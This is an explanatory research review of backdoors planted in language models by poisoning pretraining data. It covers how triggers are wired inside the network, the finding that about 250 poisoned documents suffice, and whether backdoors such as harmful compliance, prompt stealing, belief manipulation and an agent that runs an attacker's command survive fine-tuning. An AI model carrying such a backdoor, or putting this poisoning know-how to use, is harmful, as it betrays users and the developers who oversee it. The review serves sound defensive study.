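# Internal mechanisms of backdoors planted through pretraining data poisoning

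## What is a pretraining backdoor, and what would it mean to know its mechanism?

A pretraining backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a language model acquires from manipulated texts in its pretraining corpus, the collection of writing from which the model first learns. The behaviour appears when the input contains a particular word sequence, called the trigger, and the model otherwise behaves normally. Much of a pretraining corpus comes from the public web, where outsiders can publish or edit pages, so an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

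Most research on backdoors examines only how a model behaves when it is given the trigger. A smaller group of researchers has begun to study which parts of the network produce that behaviour, and whether the model also needs those parts for its normal work. Removing a backdoor without breaking the model requires knowing both.

### How a poisoned document becomes a backdoor

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model processes billions of tokens, and at each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue a text, but it needs post-training to behave like an assistant. Post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on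 example conversations and direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

Poisoning requires only next-token prediction. In one harmless case, the developers of Gaperon, an open family of English-French models, planted a phrase during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrase as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and reports a success rate of up to 99% for the family's triggers. A poisoned document for such a backdoor might contain a paragraph of English, then the phrase, then French. Each time the model trains on one of these documents, the token after the phrase is French, so the weights shift slightly towards predicting French there. The model also learns French grammar and the capital of Peru by this procedure.

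Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a similar switch, from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of a half-trained open model with poisoned samples mixed in. They judge this kind of backdoor by three measures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model switches language. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without a trigger on which it does not switch, and near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for prompts with a similar but wrong trigger. They also planted a different backdoor, which produces gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 poisoned documents.

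The last of these is easy to overlook but matters a good deal for understanding the mechanism. A model might switch to French on 98 of 100 triggered prompts and stay in English on 99 of 100 plain ones, but also switch on 45 of 100 prompts that end in three other words of Latin. Its ASR would be 98%, but its near-trigger accuracy only 55%. Such a model would have learned something closer to "Latin at the end of an English passage means French" than to the phrase itself, so a researcher who looked inside it for a detector of the exact phrase would not find one. To guard against this confusion, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, build ten fake Latin triggers per target language, matching the real trigger's token count word by word.

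Language switching suits this research because it harms nobody and researchers can measure it in a model that has had no post-training. Many other backdoors, such as compliance with harmful requests, show up only after fine-tuning for the task. However, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that triggers for harmful text, or triggers planted by fine-tuning, may produce quite different circuits.

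### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the later sections refer constantly to a handful of their parts. Suppose the prompt is a sentence about a harbour followed by the Latin trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model the three Latin words make nine tokens. Each token of the prompt occupies one position, and at each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in this model has 4,096 entries. The vector passes through 32 layers. Every layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP, and both add their output to the stream:

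vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so what layer 5 writes can still be present at layer 30 even if no layer in between uses it.

The attention part consists of separate heads, 32 per layer in this model. A head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the final position can draw on the whole prompt. An MLP transforms the vector at a single position and has no access to the others. We therefore know without running an experiment that some attention heads must bring together the pieces of a nine-token trigger.

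After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns the logits into probabilities, and higher logits become higher probabilities. In the logits, a switch to French appears as a rise in the scores of French words relative to English ones.

Knowing the mechanism means being able to describe the steps between the Latin tokens and those logits. Researchers call the set of components and connections that carry out a behaviour its circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of a complete circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single unit in a later MLP responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Such an account lists the parts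 with their inputs and outputs, and lets us predict what will break if one is removed. For a backdoor, it would have to cover where the trigger tokens combine, what form the resulting signal takes as it travels through the layers, and what converts it into French words.

### Reading a signal and testing whether it matters

The easiest way to look inside a model is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. An activation is any vector the model computes as it runs. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. Probes often succeed. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that language identity is recoverable throughout Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, including the middle layers that earlier work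 had described as free of it. But a successful probe shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information, which later layers may not use. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the signal may take a form the probe wasn't trained on.

A closely related idea is a direction in activation space. Subtracting the average activation for English sentences from the average for their French translations gives a French direction, and a single number measures how far any new activation lies along it. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, then check whether the output changes. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) describes a small set of dimensions that control the output language. Researchers can find them with as few as 50 sentences, and altering them switches the language while preserving the meaning.

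Steering is an intervention, so it can test whether a part of the model drives the backdoor or only correlates with it. For example, Antoun and colleagues found features in Gaperon's attention and MLP outputs that distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but deleting those features rarely stopped the switch to French.

Ablation is the bluntest intervention: remove or corrupt a component and see whether the behaviour survives. The trouble is that one activation carries many things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda point to the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the activations encode that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation destroys whatever it held of all this. Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces an activation with its value from another run, and the researcher chooses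 how the two runs differ. It takes three passes through the model:

1. A clean run on the prompt with its trigger intact, in which the researcher stores the activations.
2. A corrupted run on the same prompt with the trigger spoiled, for example by random noise or a fake trigger.
3. A patched run, which repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation with the stored one.

(The vocabulary is a trap here. In patching, "clean" describes the run with the trigger in it. In the poisoning literature a clean prompt is one without a trigger.)

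The score that Kulumba and colleagues use is a logit difference: the average logit of a set of French words minus the average logit of a set of English words, at the final position. Say it is 5 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Now patch in the output of one attention head, and suppose the score comes out at 2. The recovery is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (5 − (−1)) = 3/6 = 50%

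The numbers are invented but realistic. In the 8B Gaperon model the median is about +5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 when noise replaces it.

Restoring this one head's output closes half the gap between "trigger destroyed" and "trigger present", so the head is important, at least on these prompts. This does not mean that half of the mechanism is in the head, and the 50% figure depends on how the gap is measured. For two single words, the logit difference equals the log of the odds between them, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes, so a difference of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the French word. With just these two words considered, the same patch would recover about 84% of the gap in probability, and a researcher who only counted how often the French word ranked above the alternative might report complete success. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation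 Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of metric mattered in GPT-2 XL, where one token position looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components contribute to it roughly linearly, but they warn that a patch that damages the model can also raise it by lowering the logit of the favoured wrong answer. Lasnier and colleagues score their patches by the log-probability of the continuation's first token, so their figures are not on the same scale as Kulumba's percentages.

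High recovery can also be trivial. Overwriting the whole vector at the final position after the last layer gives 100% recovery for any behaviour in any model, because that vector already contains the result of all the earlier computation.

A component can be necessary for the backdoor without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If the backdoor fires only when head A has found the first Latin word and head B the second, restoring A alone in the corrupted run gives 0% recovery, although the backdoor cannot work without A. If either head is enough, restoring A brings French back, but corrupting A in the clean run changes nothing, because B is still enough. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend treating the two patching directions as separate experiments. Kulumba and colleagues also run the second kind, corrupting one activation in an otherwise clean run, and report the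 result as "mitigation", which is 100% minus recovery. Real models do contain backup components that take over when others fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

Finally, a patch transfers everything the activation holds, including things the researcher did not have in mind. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) patched Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model with no planted trigger. They took the final-position vector from a translation the model did well and wrote it into a failing translation of the same sentence, one layer at a time. When the good translation was into English, the improvement on a standard quality score rose from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16. A vector from an unrelated sentence produced almost the same rise, from 7.8 to 28.5, so at that depth the patch had supplied only an instruction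 to write English, not the content of the sentence. The matching sentence did noticeably better only at layer 17, where it improved the score by 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for the unrelated one. Without such controls, a researcher can use patching to identify the right place and still misdescribe what happens there.

### Entangled, distributed, high-dimensional

Entanglement, distribution and dimensionality are easy to confuse because each makes a backdoor hard to remove. A backdoor is entangled if its components also serve normal behaviour, so that removing it damages that behaviour. To test for this, a researcher removes the backdoor's components and tests the model on ordinary French. A backdoor is distributed if many components share its causal effect and none carries much of it. To measure this, the researcher patches components one at a time and compares their shares of the effect.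 A backdoor's dimensionality is the number of independent directions in activation space needed to carry its signal. To measure it, the researcher restores or erases the signal along a few chosen directions and counts how many are needed.

Small invented cases show that a backdoor can have any of these properties without the other two.

Suppose one attention head in layer 20 keeps the model writing in French whenever the text so far is French, by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. The trigger activates the same head, and patching that head recovers 95% of the switch to French. The backdoor occupies only one component and one direction, but it is thoroughly entangled with the model's ordinary French writing, because deleting the head also removes the model's ability to stay in French.

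The backdoor could also be spread across forty heads that do nothing on ordinary text. Each head recognises the trigger and adds a fortieth of the required push, all in the same direction. If the pushes add linearly, no head recovers more than 2.5% of the effect, so a search for a single "backdoor head" would fail. Although this mechanism is highly distributed, a defender who found all forty heads could delete them without affecting the model's French.

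An example of high dimensionality alone is a single MLP in the last layer that is idle except after the trigger. It makes French legal vocabulary more likely if the prompt is about law, French cooking terms if it is a recipe, and so on for twenty topics, each along a separate direction. Deleting the MLP removes the backdoor without affecting the model's other behavior. Erasing one direction would completely stop the trigger from working in the other two cases, but here the model would still switch to French on nineteen of the twenty topics.

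A one-dimensional signal can involve nearly every number in the vector, because a single direction usually has nonzero entries in most of the 4,096 coordinates. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard than counting directions. It calls a feature multi-dimensional only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. By that standard, the topic-dependent MLP has 20 one-dimensional features, since only one is active at a time. The days of the week do meet the standard in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where their activations lie in order around a circle. A single direction can't represent that circle, because Tuesday and Sunday fall on the same point along the axis through Monday.

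The other two properties are matters of degree, and both depend on which part of the network one examines. Every switch to French must end in higher logits for French words, and ordinary French text uses the same final matrix, so some sharing is unavoidable at the output. How far back into the network that sharing extends is an open question. Distribution depends on the unit of measurement. In the forty-head case, patching the entire final-position vector after the last of the forty heads would recover the full effect, and the mechanism would look perfectly concentrated.

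In real networks too, a signal can have one property without having another that sounds similar. The switch to English that Qian and Scherrer found behaves like a single direction, since adding the difference between two average activations reproduces it. But when they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, no small set of entries reproduced the effect. Some of that failure may be due to the tool, which never reconstructs an activation exactly. Still, the result suggests that a signal that behaves like one direction won't necessarily be simple in every other description.

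In these terms, the central question is whether backdoors learned in pretraining are more entangled with the model's ordinary computation, and more distributed over its components, than backdoors added by fine-tuning. Intuitively, they might be, because the components that handle French are still forming when the model trains on the poisoned documents, so the response to the trigger and the ability to use French can develop in the same components. But fine-tuning could also produce entanglement. It starts from a network whose components for French are already formed, and in a short training run the easiest solution may be to connect the trigger directly to them.

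The studies by Lasnier, Kulumba, Antoun and their colleagues all examine Gaperon, whose triggers were planted during pretraining. They can measure how entangled or distributed such a backdoor is, but they have no fine-tuned backdoor to compare it with. A direct comparison would require planting the same language switch in the same model, once through pretraining and once through fine-tuning, then measuring how much ordinary French the model loses when each backdoor is removed and how much of the switch the few strongest components account for.

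## How many poisoned documents does it take, and why does model size matter so little?

In the largest published test, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. That assumption made large models look hard to poison, because they train on more text. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at that test's average length.

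### One count for four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier scaling work had found to be roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to vary corpus size independently of model size. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

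The backdoor was meant to make models produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random tokens. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the score was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. Text was visibly broken at an increase of 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, every model finished training with an increase of more than 200.

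The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the poisoned share of the corpus works out as follows:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | One poisoned document per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
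| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 and the backdoor works just as well.

With only three poison counts tested, the final results alone can't rule out a threshold that rises from 110 documents to 240 as models grow. The training curves narrow this down. Because the poison is spread evenly, two models with the same poison count have processed about the same number of poisoned documents at the same fraction of their training, and the backdoor was about equally strong in both. The match was closer with 500 documents, where the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout training, than with 250.

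A second difficulty is that model and corpus grow together in the main comparison, so a flat result could come from two opposing effects that cancel out. Only the runs with half and double the training data change corpus size alone. The backdoor's strength hardly changed over that fourfold range, but these runs cover just the two smallest models.

### Mixture, density and timing

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues used a half-trained model to vary other conditions on their English-to-German switch. They chose the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family whose developers published intermediate checkpoints and everything needed to resume training from them. Each training step processes a batch of texts, here 1,024, and updates the weights once. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the texts in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step,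 every second step or every fifth step.

Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned texts had similar attack success rates (ASR), even though the runs with less frequent poison had gone through much more clean text by then. (The paper has conflicting figures for the length of these runs, 100 steps in one place and 300 in another, and its overall poisoning rates do not match the batch settings. The comparison at equal counts survives this, but the exact rates are best ignored.)

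The density of poisoned texts in each batch was an exception. When they made up more of each batch, the model needed more of them in total to reach the same attack success rate. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that a few dense batches provide too few. They leave this explanation open, and note that a realistic attacker would rarely get many poisoned documents into one batch.

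They then tested whether the timing of the poison matters. They took checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps of a 143,000-step run and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned text, using the same learning rate (which sets the size of each update) to make the comparison fair. Every checkpoint reached a high ASR after four batches. When they used the original run's learning rate at each point instead, the number of batches needed stayed roughly the same, though the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results. A nearly finished model therefore learned the switch as fast as one a quarter of the way through training, so this backdoor does not have to develop alongside the model's language abilities. Clean accuracy was unaffected, and near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat but recovered with further clean training.

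An appendix to the paper summarises the Pythia results in a formula, which the researchers obtained by an automated search over simple expressions:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

As b grows, the exponent 0.37^b shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 100%. Corpus size does not appear in the formula. The appendix defines b as the number of poisoned samples, which cannot be right if a sample is a single text. Putting in numbers gives

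- b = 1: 14%
- b = 2: 48%
- b = 3: 76%
- b = 4: 90%

In the formula, b almost certainly counts poisoned batches rather than individual texts, so b = 4 means 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 poisoned texts. Four is exactly the number of fully poisoned batches that the checkpoints needed. If b counted texts, four would be enough for a reliable backdoor, in a paper where 100 documents failed to produce even gibberish. On this reading, the formula does not support the idea that a handful of documents can poison a model. A fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect on the fit.

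### The same pattern in fine-tuning, and an oddity

Souly and colleagues repeated the test in fine-tuning, where much smaller datasets let them vary the amount of clean data more widely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. When the backdoor was a switch to German, GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% ASR somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance, but the researchers could not establish why because OpenAI does not publish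 the details of its fine-tuning method.

Here the fitted formula does include the size of the dataset, n:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

In this case b counts individual examples. Setting the ASR to 80% and solving for b gives

b = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/0.8)] / ln(1/0.9)

The required number of poisoned examples depends on the logarithm of a logarithm of n, so it barely grows. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it from about 32 to about 37, or 17%. Both numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 examples the real runs took, perhaps because the paper rounds the constant 0.9, but the 17% does not depend on that constant. More clean data therefore dilutes the poison a little, though a small attacker would hardly notice.

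The Llama runs provide limited evidence about dilution. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the number of refusals rose and fell with the number of poisoned examples. The amount of ordinary harmless instruction data varied by two orders of magnitude, but that data does little to reinforce or counteract the backdoor.

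Souly and colleagues placed all the poison at either the beginning or the end of fine-tuning and got a result they could not explain. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning, even though thousands of clean ones followed, but not at the end, where 100 worked very well. Since the runs differ only in when the clean data comes, the researchers conclude that clean fine-tuning makes a model harder to poison with twenty examples but does not fully erase a backdoor that twenty examples have already planted. In support of this, poisoning at the end took fewer examples in a 1,000-example run than in a 10,000-example one. The effect may be fragile. According to one caption in the same appendix, early poison was mostly ineffective, and when the learning rate fell steadily during training, late poison also failed because the last updates were tiny.

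This is hard to reconcile with the Pythia result, where the amount of earlier clean training made no difference. But the Pythia checkpoint test was much coarser. Its smallest dose was a batch of 1,024 poisoned texts, so a difference of a few dozen would not have shown up.

### Where the count does change

In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) also found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

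That minimum is many times higher than the 50 to 90 examples needed for a language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo. The models and methods differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the behaviour, but the number clearly varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly cautions against reading too much into the 250-document figure, because the backdoor produced gibberish, which is about as simple as a backdoor gets, and the largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

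Harder behaviours do seem to require more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the post-trained agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, this rose to 20%. Both figures come from single runs, and an intermediate number of documents did worse than the lowest, so the results are quite noisy. We also can't tell how much of the difficulty lies in learning the behaviour and how much in keeping it through post-training, because the base models hardly showed it before they had learned the format of an agent's conversations.

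Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, and in these models, size mattered a lot. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus and the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Because the corpus size was fixed, these results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows.

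The clearest evidence that corpus size can matter comes from research on memorisation. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the corpus in one to 256 copies. At the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every task. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one and needed fewer copies to do so. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter remembered them better than a model that saw them throughout.

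The spacing between copies probably doesn't explain why inserted facts fade in a larger corpus when a backdoor does not, because it was similar in the two studies. With 256 copies in 500 billion tokens, a text appears about once every 2 billion tokens, and poisoned documents appeared about once every billion tokens in the training data of Souly's 13-billion-parameter model. Competition from similar texts may be a better explanation. A biography that gives someone's birthplace looks much like thousands of others with different birthplaces, and the model has to keep them apart, whereas the trigger is a rare string that is always followed by the same kind of text. Every poisoned document also repeats one simple rule, while a memorised passage has to be stored word by word. Nobody has tested these explanations on a common set of models.

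The two studies may also be compatible. In Hubble, a larger corpus weakened memory and a larger model strengthened it. If backdoors behave the same way, the two effects would work against each other in Souly's main comparison, where the largest corpus always went to the largest model. A small model with a very large corpus would then be harder to poison than the 250-document result suggests. None of Souly's models trained from scratch got more than about 40 tokens per parameter, even in the double-corpus runs. Commercial developers use far more tokens per parameter. Wei and colleagues put Llama 3's training corpus at 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

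### What could keep the count constant

A rough calculation shows why a constant count isn't as strange as it first looks. Each text in a batch contributes its own adjustment to the weights. If we ignore the refinements of modern training methods and hold the learning rate and batch size fixed, the total change over a training run is

total change = (learning rate / batch size) × (sum of adjustments from poisoned texts + sum of adjustments from clean texts)

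The first sum has one term per poisoned document, however large the corpus is. Adding clean text makes the second sum longer, but this weakens the backdoor only if the clean adjustments counteract the poisoned ones. Clean text should have little effect on the model's response to a string that never occurs in it. On this account, the backdoor's strength depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the corpus.

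Souly's results show that the adjustments don't simply add up. If they did, a learning rate 16 times higher would cut the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of 16. In GPT-3.5-turbo, it cut the number needed for 80% ASR from 90 to 20, a factor of 4.5. Simple addition would also make the placement of the poison irrelevant, but packing it densely into batches wasted some of it.

The hypothesis of successive gradient steps, in which updates have to build on each other, would explain this waste. All the adjustments in one batch start from the same weights, so the hundredth poisoned text in a batch largely repeats what the first one contributed. In a later batch, it could add to a partly formed backdoor. The density experiment is consistent with this but doesn't isolate it, since changing the density at a fixed number of texts changes both the number of updates and the strength of each.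 The number of updates also can't be the only factor. Four fully poisoned batches were enough for the language switch in Pythia, whereas 100 documents failed to plant gibberish in the models trained from scratch. Nearly all of those documents would have landed in separate batches, since even the smallest model's 12 billion tokens would make about 5,700 batches at Pythia's batch size. This suggests that a few strong updates can have the same effect as many weak ones, though the comparison is rough because the backdoors were different.

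The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a model with 20 times more parameters should need the same number of updates. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues raise this as a reason why extra clean data might not protect them. The results from Hu's agents and from Hubble support the general point. But if larger models need fewer poisoned documents and larger corpora require more, the count stays constant only if the two effects happen to nearly cancel. If larger corpora made no difference, as the checkpoint results suggest, the 13-billion-parameter model should have needed fewer documents than the smallest one, and its learning curve gave no clear sign of that. The coincidence is easier to believe if both effects are small over this range, and the 17% growth in the fine-tuning formula is at least small. Settling the question would require varying model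 size and corpus size independently over a wide range, for one backdoor. Souly's half and double runs are a first step.

No theory yet explains why model size matters so little. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. An attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α and gives them the wrong label. A purely linear neuron tilts towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, and the trigger moves a test point a distance α in the same direction, so the attack's success depends on πα². An attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger for the same effect. Adding a squared term that lines up with the trigger makes the neuron detect the trigger, and success then depends on πα⁴, so the same reduction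 in poisoned data requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger.

This may help explain why networks that learn their own features are so easy to poison. Seddik and Seddik present it as consistent with Souly's finding, but it does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents. For a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas require a fixed *fraction* of poison, which is the assumption Souly and colleagues set out to overturn. The analysis leaves out corpus size because it solves for the neuron's best weights given unlimited data. A theory that explains the constant count would have to track the weights through a finite training run.

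For some kinds of damage, the poisoned fraction is the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of a pretraining corpus without planting a trigger, and found that the model's perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. This fits the calculation above, because corrupted text without a trigger changes the model's predictions for ordinary text, and training on every clean document counteracts that change.

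Clean text may help a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer everything in German, had it write lists of numbers, and paired the lists with requests that mentioned a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the instruction, for requests with another name or no name, a new copy answered in German on 72% of prompts with the chosen name and on none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

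Their explanation is a small regression problem. Suppose the model can attribute the German tendency to the task (continuing a list of numbers) or to the name. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so the data require only that

task weight + name weight ≈ 1

and the model's preference for simple solutions puts most of the weight on the task. The clean examples have the same task without the name, and they require a task weight of about 0. That leaves the name to carry the whole effect.

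The result depends on how closely the clean data resembles the poison. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor, and no amount of matching clean data could make up for too few poisoned examples. Souly's poisoned documents, by contrast, display the planted behaviour openly, so the model does not have to infer it. More clean text did not strengthen those backdoors. Still, ordinary pretraining text has some of the same effect as Clarke's clean examples. It contains a great many English passages that continue in English, so a model that responded to the poison by switching language everywhere would predict nearly the whole corpus badly. Training on clean text therefore discourages switching except when the trigger is present.

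None of these experiments includes clean documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger, so the idea that backdoors need few poisoned documents because the corpus contains no counterexamples remains untested. If it is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the size of the corpus when the trigger is a phrase that people already use, since a larger corpus would contain more counterexamples.

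## Do these backdoors survive later training?

Some pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, while others nearly disappear. The outcome depends on the planted behaviour, how well the model learned it and what the later training data contains. Survival is limited evidence about a backdoor's mechanism, since the backdoor could last because the model also relies on its components for other tasks, or because later training never changes them.

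### From a poisoned corpus to a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison a pretraining corpus and follow the effect through post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poison. They poisoned each model for one of four objectives. Three are backdoors that make the model produce gibberish (denial of service), repeat a prompt that may contain private instructions (prompt stealing), or comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking). The fourth, belief manipulation, has no trigger and is meant to make the model favour a chosen product or a false fact for every user.

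The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing assistants. The researchers used a different format for post-training, because a real attacker wouldn't know that format in advance. They post-trained with SFT on helpful conversations and safe answers, then with DPO on the same datasets.

Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after both stages of later training. A backdoor can meet this standard even if it has lost much of its strength. For most objectives, they had no figure for the original strength, because the attacks target conversations and a base model is hard to test on those. Instead, they describe the base models' behavior through sample outputs from the 7-billion-parameter models.

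| Objective | Before post-training (samples only) | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Random characters after the trigger | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and no difference from an unpoisoned model without the trigger |
| Prompt stealing | Near-perfect repetition of a 50-token prompt | Above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a handwritten attack gets from an unpoisoned model; at 604 million, less |
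| Jailbreaking | A rambling answer to a harmful request | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | A recommendation of the chosen printer brand | A consistent shift towards the planted answers, for products and for facts |

The paper's headline is that three of the four attacks persist, but since one of the three has no trigger, only two backdoors did.

The researchers also tested lower poisoning rates for the denial-of-service backdoor. Poisoning 0.01% of the corpus worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and 0.001% was still clearly effective after SFT and DPO. The lowest rate they tried was 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. The 250 documents that planted gibberish in Souly's models fall between the two, at 420,000 tokens. These results don't settle whether the 250-document backdoor would survive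 in a finished chatbot, and Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted the gibberish and prompt-stealing backdoors together in a single pretraining run but tested the model without any safety tuning, so its replication adds no evidence on survival.

The jailbreaking result doesn't show whether post-training removes backdoors, because the model never properly learned the backdoor. Even before safety training, it could not reliably produce the behaviour. Jailbreaking requires a coherent answer to a harmful request, and the poison had not taught the model to chat coherently. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) wrote in the original version of their paper that conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor, but they withdrew this explanation in the conference version.

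Although the measured attack failed completely, the trigger still affected those models after SFT and DPO. It often made their answers incoherent, while an unpoisoned model answered the same prompts normally. The poisoned models had therefore learned to respond to the trigger and kept that response through later training.

### A backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning

Testing only the base model can greatly underestimate how often a backdoor will work after later training, as the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues shows. Its triggers were file paths containing a certain company's name. In their 4-billion-parameter models, again allowing 32 attempts per prompt, the success rate after pretraining averaged 30% and ranged from 1% to 85% across three training seeds. The average rose to 92.0% after SFT on clean data, then was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a last stage of reinforcement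 learning, which rewarded the agent for completing command-line tasks. The success rate per attempt rose from 3.8% after pretraining to 48.7% after SFT and 50.9% at the end.

The backdoor was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, but it followed the same pattern: 0.4% after pretraining, 13.1% after SFT, 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% at the end.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible, apparently by teaching the model the chat format. That increase would hide any weakening of the backdoor, so the figures don't measure how much of it the fine-tuning erased.

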